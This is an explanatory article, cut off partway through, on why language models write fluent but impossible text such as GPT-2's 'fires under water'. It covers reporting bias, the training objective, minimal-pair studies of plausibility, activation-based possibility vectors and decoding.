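# Plausible but nonsensical text from large language models: the "fires under water" error, its causes, its detection and its future

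## What the "fires under water" error was and what counts as nonsense

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It can produce grammatical, confidently worded sentences that describe something impossible or contradict the previous line. The standard example comes from OpenAI's announcement of its GPT-2 model on 14 February 2019. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed three weaknesses in the model's output: repetitive text, "world modeling failures" and unnatural switches of topic. As an example of a world modeling failure, OpenAI said that the model sometimes wrote about fires happening under water.

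None of the samples in OpenAI's announcement contains an underwater fire, and the company did not report how often one appeared. The example is less simple than it looks, because some fires do burn under water.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It collected pages linked from posts on the forum site Reddit that had at least three points of "karma", reasoning that somebody had found them interesting, educational or funny. This filter favoured readable pages but let in jokes, fiction and mistakes. GPT-2 was what researchers now call a base model, trained only to predict text, without the post-training on instructions, ratings or rewards that companies have since added.

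OpenAI reported that it took a few tries to get a good sample from GPT-2. On topics common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, the model seemed to produce reasonable samples about 50% of the time, and it could do badly on technical or esoteric subjects. The company did not define "reasonable", so the figure is closer to an impression than a measurement, and it does not separate nonsense from other faults. Staff also picked the published samples by hand, though they thought them "not too unrepresentative". GPT-2 is obsolete, and its error rate is a poor guide to the models of 2026, but its samples are still good teaching material because their mistakes are large and easy to see.

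### How a language model writes

Language modeling is the task of predicting the next word in a sequence, and Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, point out that the idea has been around for decades. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such predictions:

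p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each s is a token, the unit that the model reads and writes. A common word is usually a single token, and a rare one is split into several. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the smallest of which were single bytes, so it could represent any string. The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

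Suppose the text so far is "The fire burned under the". The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A good model would give *bridge* or *pot* a fairly high probability, *water* a lower one, and *of* almost none. This calculation has no term for heat or oxygen, so anything the model has learned about combustion can affect its writing only by changing those probabilities.

A procedure called decoding turns the model's probabilities into text by picking a token, appending it, and running the model again on the longer text. Sampling is a form of decoding that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.2 is picked one time in five on average. Radford and colleagues generated most of their printed samples with top-k sampling, which at each step excluded all but the 40 most probable tokens. GPT-2 never revised a token it had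 already produced.

Surprisal and perplexity are both calculated from the same probabilities. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. Using natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of about 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a text. On WikiText-103, a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, Radford and colleagues measured a perplexity of 37.5 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 17.5 for the largest. The largest model was roughly as uncertain at each word as if it were choosing among 17 or 18 equally likely candidates. Perplexity in this use measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, not whether the text it generates makes sense.

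### Two specimens

The best-known GPT-2 sample begins with a human-written prompt about scientists who find a herd of unicorns in a remote Andean valley and discover that the animals speak perfect English. In GPT-2's continuation, a scientist names the animals "after their distinctive horn", but the next sentence calls them "four-horned". This is a consistency error, a statement that contradicts something the same text has established. "Four-horned" also contradicts the word *unicorn*, which means one-horned.

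The prompt introduced the talking unicorns, so a reader wants the continuation to accept them, and they don't count as an error. The errors are places where the text contradicts its own story, which it does more than once. The unicorns were unknown to science until this expedition, yet in the next paragraph a mystery about them is solved "after almost two centuries". In one theory of their origin, the first unicorns came from a meeting between a human and a unicorn, which requires a unicorn to exist before the first ones. Radford and colleagues chose this sample from ten, so it was a favourable example.

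The other example continues a line of *Lord of the Rings* pastiche in which the elf Legolas and the dwarf Gimli advance on a band of orcs. Slate Star Codex's *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?*, a blog essay from the week after the announcement, reprints it in full. Gimli is "among the first to charge at the orcs", but some lines later he has been "in the thick of the battle but hadn't taken part in it". The later clause is nearly nonsensical on its own, though a medic could stand in the thick of a battle without fighting. It is also a consistency error, because the earlier charge rules out that kind of explanation, and a reader has to remember the charge to be certain that the clause is wrong.

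The same short passage contains all three of the weaknesses that OpenAI listed:

- The orcs answer with "claws, claws, and claws", which is repetition.
- The morning mist clears as the heroes march away and the day turns to dusk, a world modeling failure, since hours have vanished between two halves of a sentence.
- The battle then gives way to Frodo waking in a bedroom in Rivendell, which is a topic switch.

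Slate Star Codex admired the big picture, which had the right characters and genre conventions, but called the details a mess. Characters appear and vanish, and the text is inconsistent about whether there is one Ring or two. The essay compared the text to a dream, which is a fair description of how it reads. It also tried to explain the likeness through neuroscience, but acknowledged that these explanations were guesswork.

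Similar faults appear in the unselected completions that Radford and colleagues also printed, so selection does not explain them. In one, an American captain is born in 1829 "during the Revolution" and joins the army in 1836, at the age of seven. The paper's closest example to a fire under water is a summary of a news article about private submarines. GPT-2 wrote that one vessel can dive to 984 feet and can also reach the bottom of the ocean, which on average is more than ten times as deep. Either claim would be plausible on its own.

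### Fluent, coherent and true

All of these passages are fluent. Fluency is how grammatical and natural a text sounds, whatever its content. Coherence is how well its parts fit with each other and with the world it describes, so that one consistent reading is possible. People who evaluate machine translation have long judged an output's language separately from its content. Serrano and colleagues describe how a judge can rate a translation's fluency from the output alone, but needs the original or a reference translation to rate its faithfulness.

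In 1957, the linguist Noam Chomsky gave the classic example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Nothing can be both green and colorless, and ideas have no color and do not sleep. Yet an English speaker will read the sentence aloud with normal intonation, whereas the same words in reverse order are ungrammatical as well as nonsensical. A sentence can therefore be completely fluent but almost entirely incoherent, and a reader who skims for tone will notice only the fluency.

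Nonsense also differs from ordinary falsehood. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 on factual questions and listed the 30 answers to which it gave the highest probability. Asked for the largest US state by land mass, the model answered California (59.2% probability) instead of Alaska. Asked which state forms the western boundary of Montana, it answered Montana (52.3%) instead of Idaho. The first answer is an ordinary falsehood, since we can easily imagine a country in which California is the largest state. The second is nonsense because a state cannot lie along its own western edge.

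The California answer is a hallucination, the usual name for a false or unsupported statement by a model. A hallucination may be coherent, and the dangerous ones generally are. Hallucinations and nonsense therefore call for different checks. A reader needs an atlas or a good memory to catch the California error, but can catch the Montana error just by reading the question and the answer together. A model could in principle stop writing nonsense and still invent facts, so a drop in one kind of error is not evidence of a drop in the other.

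### Improbable, impossible, inconceivable

Strange events come in grades. *Shades of Zero* (2025) set out short descriptions of events in matched series, in which only the ending changes:

| Event | Probable | Improbable | Impossible | Inconceivable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chilling a drink using | ice | snow | fire | yesterday |
| baking a cake inside | an oven | an airfryer | a freezer | a sigh |
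| washing your hair with | shampoo | detergent | a rainbow | applause |
| smashing a pumpkin using | a hammer | a boulder | a leaf | a number |

Any two entries in a row make a minimal pair, which is two texts that differ only in the feature under test. If a researcher compares a model's probabilities for *snow* and *fire* after the same opening words, they can attribute the difference to the ending.

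*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the grades. An improbable event is possible but not commonplace. An impossible event violates a known law of nature, though it might happen in a world with other laws. An inconceivable event cannot be assessed in any possible world, because its description contains a conceptual mistake. Chilling a drink with yesterday is inconceivable because a day is not the sort of thing that can cool or fail to cool a drink. Linguists call the broken rule a selectional restriction, which limits the words a verb can combine with. For example, whatever sleeps must be alive. Chomsky's sentence breaks several of these restrictions. *Shades of Zero* also includes a fifth ending for each event, used only in testing models, which is ungrammatical and so no longer fluent, as in "chilling a drink using onto".

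The boundaries are less sharp than they appear in the table. The type of gas refrigerator found in camper vans chills drinks using fire, since a small flame drives its cooling cycle. People don't think of it when they read the phrase without context, so "impossible" reasonably describes what they picture. But the label applies only to that picture, which a few words of explanation can change.

### Why a fire under water is not pure nonsense

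The same holds for OpenAI's example. Some flares burn under water because their chemicals supply the oxygen, and salvage divers cut steel with torches that are fed oxygen. In June 2000, on the way to the Sydney Olympics, a diver carried a burning Olympic torch along part of the Great Barrier Reef. In one episode of the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, whose characters live on the sea floor, a campfire goes out when somebody wonders aloud how it can burn there. The joke works because viewers understand the picture and know what is wrong with it.

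*Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (Olsen and Padó, 2026) distinguishes anomalous sentences from pure nonsense. An anomalous sentence sounds wrong alone but makes sense in some context. For example, "The building bounced through the party" makes sense if the party is a costume party. Pure nonsense, such as "settling dog transparent", cannot be interpreted in any context. By this test, a fire under water is anomalous. It is not odd in a report about a diver with a flare, but it is an error in a news story about a house fire if the house is at the bottom of a lake and the story doesn't explain why. The error is a mismatch between the sentence and the world that the rest of the text describes, so a reader who sees only the sentence cannot tell whether it is an error.

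Olsen and Padó studied how much supposed nonsense is merely anomalous. They took 40 sentences at random from each of five collections that earlier researchers had assembled as examples of implausible, impossible or meaningless language. The sentences ranged from wrong sizes ("A plane entered a car") and lifeless things treated as living ("Every pie knows Eva") to scrambled metaphors ("The date was a bus"). Two small language models, Microsoft's Phi 4 Mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each wrote, for each sentence, a short context in which it would make sense. Sixteen crowdworkers then rated the sentences from 1, "nonsensical", to 7, "makes sense", first alone and then with a context.

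Raters found a good deal of sense in the collections even without a context, giving an average rating of about 3.9, close to the middle of the scale. With a context, the average rose to 5.33 for Phi's versions and 5.38 for Llama's. The share of sentences that Olsen and Padó count as purely nonsensical fell from 45.5% to 24.5%.

When raters saw a context, they gave the lowest score, 1, in only 56 of some 800 ratings, or 7%. Yet 24.5% of the sentences, or 49 out of 200, were counted as purely nonsensical. Both figures can be correct only if one rating of 1 out of four was enough to put a sentence in that category. Under a stricter rule, such as requiring a 1 from a majority of raters, far fewer sentences in the collections would have counted as pure nonsense, both before and after.

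The raters also disagreed a great deal. Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two people rank items, was 0.164, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no relation and negative values indicate opposite orders. The ratings of any single sentence are therefore unreliable. Such noise can make a sentence with an unusually low first score rise on the second reading, but it would not by itself raise the average of the whole set by a point and a half. The study's design might account for part of the rise. Every rater saw the sentence alone and then with an explanation, and no comparison group read an irrelevant context, so some raters may have given higher scores just because there was an explanation.

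Still, the differences between collections are what one would expect if context really made sentences more sensible. Sentences about impossible sizes, which most resemble the underwater fire, gained the most, about 2.1 points on average. The models often made sense of them by introducing an art installation or a toy, such as a child's ship that sinks in a cereal bowl. Both raters gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" a 1 on its own, but it reached 6 with a context in which lightning flashed over a painting and made the objects in it seem to run. Neither model found a context that helped "The posterity conducts the origin" make sense.

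These results also don't line up with the grades of strangeness. Lepori and colleagues class "The laptop bought the teacher" as inconceivable, because buying requires a living buyer. "Some cake was talking about Brian", one of the sentences in Olsen and Padó's sample, breaks the same kind of rule, but a model placed it in a story where objects come to life, which anyone who has read a fairy tale can follow. An expert's label of "inconceivable" therefore doesn't guarantee that a sentence is pure nonsense, and a program that discards every sentence that breaks such a rule will discard fairy tales as well as nonsense.

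A context can also make a sentence intelligible by stating something false. One of the models explained "Small bush wins no more" as a poker colloquialism. The explanation is fluent and coherent and gives the sentence a meaning, but it appears to be a hallucination, since Olsen and Padó found no trace of the expression online.

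## Why a language model gives impossible events a high probability

A model can write about a fire under water only if, after a passage about the sea, it gives the word *fire* enough probability for sampling to pick it occasionally. A base model learns these probabilities by being trained to predict the next token, over billions of tokens. The error comes partly from how those predictions are scored and partly from what people do and don't write down.

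### The training objective

A new model's parameters are random numbers, and its predictions are worthless. The training program feeds it text and goes through the same steps at every position:

1. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A score can be any number, positive or negative.
2. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
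3. The program looks up the token that really came next and computes its surprisal.
4. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made this surprisal lower.

The softmax gives token i the probability

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V))

where zᵢ is the token's score and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Researchers call the average surprisal over the training text the cross-entropy loss, and it rises and falls with perplexity.

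Suppose the training text reads "The fire burned under the bridge", and the model gives *bridge* a probability of 0.2. The loss at that position is 1.6, however the model divides the remaining 0.8 among words such as *pot*, *water* and *of*, because the loss depends only on the probability of the word that came next. The loss therefore includes no extra penalty for an impossible ending such as *water*.

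Training lowers the score of every token that did not come next, including impossible ones, in proportion to the token's current probability. A token at 0.5 is therefore pushed down 500 times as strongly as a token at 0.001, so training corrects large errors quickly and small ones very slowly.

A language model gives every token a probability above zero, however low the token's score, because it calculates the probability from the exponential of the score, and the exponential of any finite number is positive. A computer may round the smallest probabilities down to zero, and a decoding procedure can remove unlikely tokens afterwards. The loss also penalizes probabilities of zero. A token with probability zero has infinite surprisal, so a model that gave an ending zero probability would have an infinite loss the first time that ending appeared in the training text.

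With unlimited text and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. If *fire* followed 2% of passages of a certain kind, the best prediction would give it a probability of 2%, whether those passages came from newspapers or comic books. A perfect base model would perfectly predict what people write, which differs somewhat from what happens in the world.

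### What people write and what they leave out

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme called the mismatch between the world and its description in text "reporting bias". They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The word *murdered* appeared 2.8 million times and *breathed* 725,000 times. Writers said that someone "was late" about fifteen times as often as they said that someone "was on time". Per mile travelled in the United States, motorcycles crashed more than 600 times as often as planes, but plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

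Counts of single phrases are a crude measure, since people also write *breathing*, but counting other verb forms would not make murder as rare relative to breathing in text as it is in life. Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to two habits. People leave out what their listeners already know, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as a rule of cooperative conversation, and they talk about what is interesting. Writers rarely state some basic physical facts, such as that people can't walk through walls. Many books mention that water puts out fire, but a newspaper report on a shipwreck will not add that nothing is burning underwater.

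Text does carry some of this knowledge indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Learning these assumptions helps a model predict the words in such sentences.

Studies of color suggest that larger models overcome reporting bias, up to a point. Writers seldom call a banana yellow, because readers already know that it is. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colors in text with the colors that people gave for the same objects. On most measures, the match was worse for objects with a single typical color, such as bananas. Small models such as GPT-2 amplified this bias. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked much larger models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, for the typical colors of objects. They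 concluded that models trained on text alone can overcome certain types of reporting bias.

Other omissions are harder to make up for. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examines models that learn from images and their captions. Somebody who captions a photo of a boy throwing a ball won't write that the ball will then fall. Kamath and colleagues estimated that in LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web images, only 0.1% of captions really described where one thing was in relation to another, and 0.1% mentioned what was absent from the picture. On tests of these skills, and of counting and temporal order, open models scored on average 54 percentage points below people. More data and larger models did not produce the skills, but captions from annotators told to state the obvious did help. Captions are much terser than books, so a model trained on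 ordinary text probably has more information to learn from. But the same problem applies to any text, because a larger collection of the same kind of writing has the same gaps.

Reporting bias alone does not explain the "fires under water" error. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) point out in *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models* that this bias makes unlikely events overrepresented in text, because they are newsworthy. Impossible events don't happen, so nobody reports them, and a model should learn to give them low probabilities.

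Fiction accounts for part of the difference. Lepori and colleagues note that the web contains countless pages about fantasy worlds, as well as outright nonsense (their example is Beatles lyrics). A model that gave every impossible event a negligible probability would predict this text badly and so have a higher loss. Kauf and colleagues suggest that the ability to describe such events may be desirable, since people also use language to fantasize and speculate. But GPT-2 also made these mistakes in imitation news stories, where no reader would expect magic. A likelier cause there is that the words of an impossible sentence can fit the topic very well.

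### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a passage has described a wreck on the seabed and the vocabulary contains three words. Each word's score is the sum of two marks, one for how closely the word is related to the passage and one for how possible the thing it names would be on the seabed. *Fire* gets a high mark for relatedness because stories about shipwrecks often mention fires.

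| Word | Relatedness | Possibility | Score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 55% |
| silt | 1.0 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 33% |
| eel | 0.0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 12% |

The exponentials add up to 13.52, and each word's probability is its exponential divided by that total. The model correctly gives only *fire* a negative mark for possibility, but that mark has too little weight to stop *fire* from getting the highest probability.

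Tripling the weight on possibility lowers the score of *fire* to 0.0 and raises *silt* to 2.5 and *eel* to 1.5. Sampling would still pick *fire* about 6% of the time. At ten times the original weight, its probability is below two in a million, but no finite weight would reduce it to zero.

A real network does not divide its scores into two labelled parts, so the toy model does not prove anything about GPT-2 or any other real model. It does show that an impossible word can get the highest score even when no knowledge is missing from the model. To test whether real models behave this way, researchers need sentences in which one word is more closely related to the context but a different word makes the event possible.

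### Possible and impossible sentences in pairs

A sentence's probability reflects all its properties together. Long sentences get lower probabilities than short ones, and rare words lower them further. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) analyzed how grammar and meaning jointly determine a sentence's probability, and tested their analysis on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were unrelated. It was much more informative within minimal pairs, whose two sentences are nearly identical, and there the differences between a model's scores correlated with the differences between people's judgments.

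Odd meaning lowers a sentence's probability, sometimes by more than bad grammar does. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) reports that semantically odd prompts consistently had higher surprisal than ungrammatical ones. But researchers can't tell from a low probability alone what is wrong with a sentence, or whether anything is, so they compare sentences in pairs.

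Kauf and colleagues used 1,215 minimal pairs, counting the active and passive versions of their largest set separately. They tested five models without post-training, from Google's BERT (2018) to the 30-billion-parameter MPT (2023). A model got a pair right if it gave the plausible sentence a higher score than the implausible one. The score was the sum of the log probabilities of the sentence's tokens, or a close equivalent for models that fill in missing words.

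In 128 of the items, swapping the two nouns usually produced an impossible event, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". The models got between 93% and 98% of these right. In another 129 items, both participants were living beings, so the swap produced an unlikely event, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The models got between 74% and 84% of these right, while people got 95%.

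People scored 100% on the laptop items, partly because Kauf and colleagues had excluded raters who did not rate the possible versions of these items at least one point above the impossible ones on a seven-point scale. The gap between the two kinds of item does not depend on this exclusion, because all five models showed a gap, and people showed a smaller one.

Reporting bias would explain this gap fairly well. If text overrepresents unlikely events, a model will have trouble telling them from likely ones, while impossible events will still be rare in text. Another compatible explanation is that the laptop sentences break a selectional restriction. A model can learn from text which nouns appear as the subject of *buy* without learning anything about shops or laptops.

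The same results show that probability is an unreliable measure of plausibility. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's ratings of the possible and impossible versions of the laptop items were 0.78 apart on average, while the models' scores were only 0.19 apart. The models' scores for the two versions of a sentence were also strongly correlated, so they depended largely on the words in the sentence and much less on who did what to whom. When Kauf and colleagues replaced the words with near-synonyms, such as "The instructor purchased the computer", people's ratings hardly changed (a correlation of 0.90 between the two wordings), but the models' scores changed a great deal (correlations from 0.27 to 0.56). Many implausible sentences had a higher probability than some unrelated plausible sentences just because their words were common.

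The largest version of GPT-2, which wrote about the underwater fires, was one of the five models, and it got 95% of the laptop items right. One reason it did so well is that the two sentences in each of these pairs contain the same words, so the impossible sentence doesn't fit the topic better than the possible one. Another is that, unlike the impossible laptop events, an underwater fire breaks no selectional restriction, because the verb *burn* doesn't restrict where a fire can burn. Kauf and colleagues recommend tests on impossible events that break no such restriction, such as "She gave birth to her mother".

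### When the impossible word fits the topic

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared unlikely but possible events with impossible events described using related words. They named their task after Holmes's remark that once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains, however improbable, must be the truth. The sentences came from earlier experiments on human readers. In one, a car "was given a parking ticket by the brake" or "by the explorer". The explorer version is unlikely but possible, while the brake version is impossible even though brakes are related to cars.

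The full design varies both whether an ending is possible and whether it is related to the topic, so every sentence frame has several endings. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" can end with the typical *doctor*, the unlikely but possible *patient* or *guest*, or the impossible *medication* or *stamp*. *Patient* and *medication* are related to the topic, while *guest* and *stamp* are not. Each English comparison had 154 pairs, and each Mandarin comparison had 57. A model got a pair right if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability.

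Michaelov and colleagues report testing 35 models, although their English results list 40. All were base models with at most 14 billion parameters, from families including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. The table gives the models' lowest and highest accuracy on the English pairs, where guessing would score 50%.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| doctor (typical, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 95.5% to 100% |
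| doctor (typical, related) | medication (related) | 85.8% to 98.1% |
| patient (unlikely, related) | stamp (unrelated) | 87.1% to 98.7% |
| patient (unlikely, related) | medication (related) | 69.0% to 79.4% |
| guest (unlikely, unrelated) | stamp (unrelated) | 68.4% to 84.5% |
| guest (unlikely, unrelated) | medication (related) | 16.8% to 42.6% |

Every model in the bottom row scored below chance (50%). Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored lowest, giving the impossible sentence the higher probability in about five pairs out of six. That result is too lopsided to come from confusion or guesswork; the probabilities followed the topic. In Mandarin, scores on the equivalent pairs ranged from 22.4% to 50%.

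*Guest* and *medication* differ in more than relatedness, so Michaelov and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted success on each English pair from the relatedness, typicality and frequency of both words. Word frequency had a large effect of its own, which they call a possible confound, but relatedness and typicality still mattered when the analysis accounted for it.

A model that predicts words by their relatedness to the topic will usually be right, because the next word is nearly always related to the topic. People also use relatedness to predict words. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment in which readers followed a story about a visit to an art museum, where the narrator waits "in a long ...". *Painting* and *toothbrush* are equally impossible there, but readers' responses showed that they had anticipated *painting* more strongly. Language models show the same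 preference. A human author, however, would not normally write that someone waited in a painting, even with a painting in mind.

### Whether the effect shrinks with size

Michaelov and colleagues tested whether larger models avoid this error. They used Pythia, a family of models that its developers released in many sizes, with snapshots saved during training. The test covered ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and twenty snapshots of each.

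On every comparison except the hardest, accuracy rose during training and the larger models tended to finish highest. No model rose above chance on the hardest comparison. Before training, when its weights were still random, the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters got 41.9% of the easy pairs (*doctor* and *stamp*) and 46.5% of the hard pairs (*guest* and *medication*) right. After training, it got 99.4% of the easy pairs right but only 28.4% of the hard ones. The smallest Pythia model, with about a five-hundredth of the parameters, finished at 29.7% on the hard pairs.

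So training made the models worse at this comparison than random numbers had been. In the terms of the toy example, they learned a lot about relatedness but too little about possibility to offset it. Michaelov and colleagues warn that the problem may get worse as models train on more data. The evidence for this is weaker. The Gemma 2 models did far worse on the hard pairs than the first generation of Gemma (under 19%, against 40% or more), but in the Qwen 2.5 family the versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters did slightly better than the smaller ones. Since 14 billion parameters is a modest size, performance may or may not stay flat in larger models.

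Several other limits matter here:

- All the impossible sentences are of one kind, in which a lifeless thing does something that only a living one can do. A fire under water is impossible for a physical reason. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier work by Jones and colleagues (2022) that comes closer, on stuffing a sweater with leaves or with water to make a pillow. GPT-3 on average gave the possible version a higher probability there, but those items kept relatedness balanced.
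- There are few items. With 154 pairs, a difference of several percentage points between two models could be luck, though the drop to 17% or 28% could not.
- The models are all base models. Post-training changes a model's probabilities, so the figures do not carry over to the assistants that most people use.

The test also compares only two endings. Hardly any writer would finish the sentence about the parking ticket with either *brake* or *explorer*, and a model may give both a tiny probability. In that case, the model will almost never write the wrong word, even if it ranks it above the other. The ranking matters more when the probability is spread over many sensible words, or when the impossible word is very strongly associated with the topic, as *fire* is with a burning ship that has just sunk.

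### What the activations contain

Lepori and colleagues responded to these results by examining language models' activations. A network passes each token through a series of layers before it computes the final scores, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. These might distinguish possible events from impossible ones even if the model's probabilities don't do so clearly.

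The method is simple. Take a minimal pair such as "Someone baked a cake inside an oven" and "Someone baked a cake inside a freezer". Run the model on both sentences, and record the activations r at the final full stop in one chosen layer. Subtract one list from the other, and average the result over all N pairs:

v = (1/N) × Σ (r_possible − r_impossible)

Lepori and colleagues call the average v a modal difference vector. It is a direction in the space of activations. To sort a new pair, they multiplied each sentence's activations by v, number by number, and added up the products. They labeled the sentence with the larger sum as the possible one. They computed a separate vector for each pair of grades, such as improbable and impossible, and chose the layer by testing on pairs they had held back.

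They built the vectors from the event descriptions in *Shades of Zero* and tested them on three other collections, including the English sentences that Michaelov and colleagues had used. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors did at least as well as sentence probability on every distinction and far better on some. They also worked on the hard pairs, such as research funded by a *microscope* or a *traveler*, where sentence probability was systematically wrong. They did so even though they were built from different mistakes. The inconceivable examples in *Shades of Zero* put abstract things in concrete roles, such as baking a cake inside a sigh, whereas a microscope is concrete but can't fund anything.

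Lepori and colleagues fitted two statistical models to predict people's judgments of whether various events were possible. One used difference vectors from Gemma 2 9B, and the other used the probabilities Gemma gave to sentences. Only 5% of people said that cleaning a cloud was possible. The prediction from the vectors was 9%, and the prediction from the probabilities was 57%. For cleaning a road, 97% of people said "possible", and the predictions were 94% from the vectors and 62% from the probabilities. The predictions from the probabilities thus differed by only 5 percentage points between the two events.

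The vectors should work better than sentence probability because sentence probability also reflects length, word frequency and topic. The two sentences of a minimal pair are nearly identical, so subtracting one vector from the other removes what they share. Averaging the results across pairs then removes whatever is specific to words such as *oven* or *freezer* and leaves the difference in possibility, which is common to all the pairs. *Shades of Zero* is also well suited to this method because its descriptions are about equally frequent in real text at all four grades, so the vectors are unlikely to be tracking frequency instead.

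The timing also differs, because the researchers read the activations at the full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence. The model computes the probability of *microscope* before it sees the word, when it has to score every token in its vocabulary at once. Recognizing that a finished sentence is impossible may well be easier than giving a low probability to every word that would make it impossible.

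The comparison somewhat favors the difference vectors, because the researchers used labelled examples to find them but not to calculate sentence probability. Labels alone don't explain the result, since random directions chosen by the same procedure did worse overall. But on the sentences with the topical trap, another baseline also did well. It used the directions along which the model's activations vary most on ordinary Wikipedia text. Part of the difference vectors' advantage on that trap may therefore come from using activations at all, rather than from the specific directions chosen.

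### Size, order and the steering test

Lepori and colleagues found a clear change at about 2 billion parameters. Below that size, the vectors transferred less well to new collections, and sentence probability was better than the vectors at telling probable from inconceivable events. The exact figure is unreliable because the study covered only eleven models. Six were below that size, and four of those were versions of GPT-2, so the small models were also mostly old, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from that of better training data. Still, the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, which puts it below that size, so its underwater fires may have been due to poor knowledge as well as poor use of that knowledge.

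Models first distinguished inconceivable events from all others, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. These distinctions emerged in the same order from small models to large ones, from early layers to late ones, and over the course of training, which the researchers studied using snapshots of a single model, OLMo 2 7B. Young children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones.

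Lepori and colleagues class a brake that hands out parking tickets as inconceivable, so the pairs that produced such low scores for Michaelov and colleagues involve a distinction that models draw early. A fire on the seabed breaks a law of nature, and telling it from something rare but real, such as a diver's burning flare, requires the distinction that models draw last.

The two papers are compatible because Michaelov and colleagues measured the models' probabilities, while Lepori and colleagues measured their activations. All five of the larger models that Lepori and colleagues studied also appear in the results of Michaelov and colleagues. Judged by their probabilities, these models got between 17% and 39% of the hardest English pairs right, but they largely pass the test when judged by their activations. Larger models also had better difference vectors but no better scores on the hard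 pairs.

A direction that lets a researcher sort sentences might not affect what the model writes, so Lepori and colleagues tested this by steering. They added a multiple of a difference vector to the activations of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, while the models continued 30 sentence openings. They then used the same model without steering to calculate the surprisal of each continuation, which is higher for less probable text. As expected, surprisal was lowest for unsteered text and increased as the steering target went from improbable to impossible to inconceivable.

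Some of the steered completions were as intended. Asked to continue "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma normally produced *spoon* or *bottle of milk*. With the vector for impossible events it produced *new song* and *video game*, and with the one for inconceivable events, *smile*. Other completions did not fit: steering Llama towards the inconceivable after "Someone hit the ball with a" gave *hammer*, *bat* and *club*, and some of Gemma's output was fragments of web page code. Almost any interference with a network's activations makes its text more surprising, and the test had no comparison with a random direction, so the rise in surprisal is weaker evidence than the order of the increases and the examples. Lepori and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. They also steered the models only towards stranger events, so they did not test the opposite direction, which would be the one to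 try for reducing nonsense.

### If the model has the information but underuses it

If Lepori and colleagues are right that mid-sized and larger models represent the difference between possible and impossible events, then a fire under water is not good evidence that a model lacks the relevant fact. Training leads a model to use that fact only as far as it helps predict text, and the topic is nearly always a better guide to the next word. A model can therefore reach a very low loss and still assign the wrong probabilities in the few places where the topic suggests a word that would make the event impossible.

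Training the model on more text about the sea might do little to fix the error, because it would add knowledge that the model may already have. Changing how strongly the model's scores depend on that knowledge, as the heavier weight did in the toy example, could do more. Post-training might do this, because it adjusts the same parameters under a different objective, but neither Lepori and colleagues nor Michaelov and colleagues tested that. A sentence's probability is also a poor guide to whether it makes sense, so a program with access to a model's activations might catch impossible sentences that a check based on probability would miss.

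However, increasing the weight on possibility everywhere would make a model worse at writing some fiction, such as a story about talking fish with a campfire on the sea floor. The difference vectors come from isolated sentences, which readers take to be about the real world. The weight has to depend on the world the text describes, which the model has to infer from the preceding words.

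## How choosing one word at a time turns small errors into nonsense

Each token the decoding procedure picks becomes part of the context for every later prediction, so an unlucky pick can also cause errors in the text that follows.

### Ways of picking a token

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which does not always produce the most probable text. Suppose a model gives *The* a probability of 0.6 as the first word and *A* a probability of 0.4, but the best continuation of *The* has a probability of 0.3 and the best continuation of *A* has 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with *The* and produces a text with a probability of at most 0.18, while starting with *A* could have produced one with a probability of 0.36.

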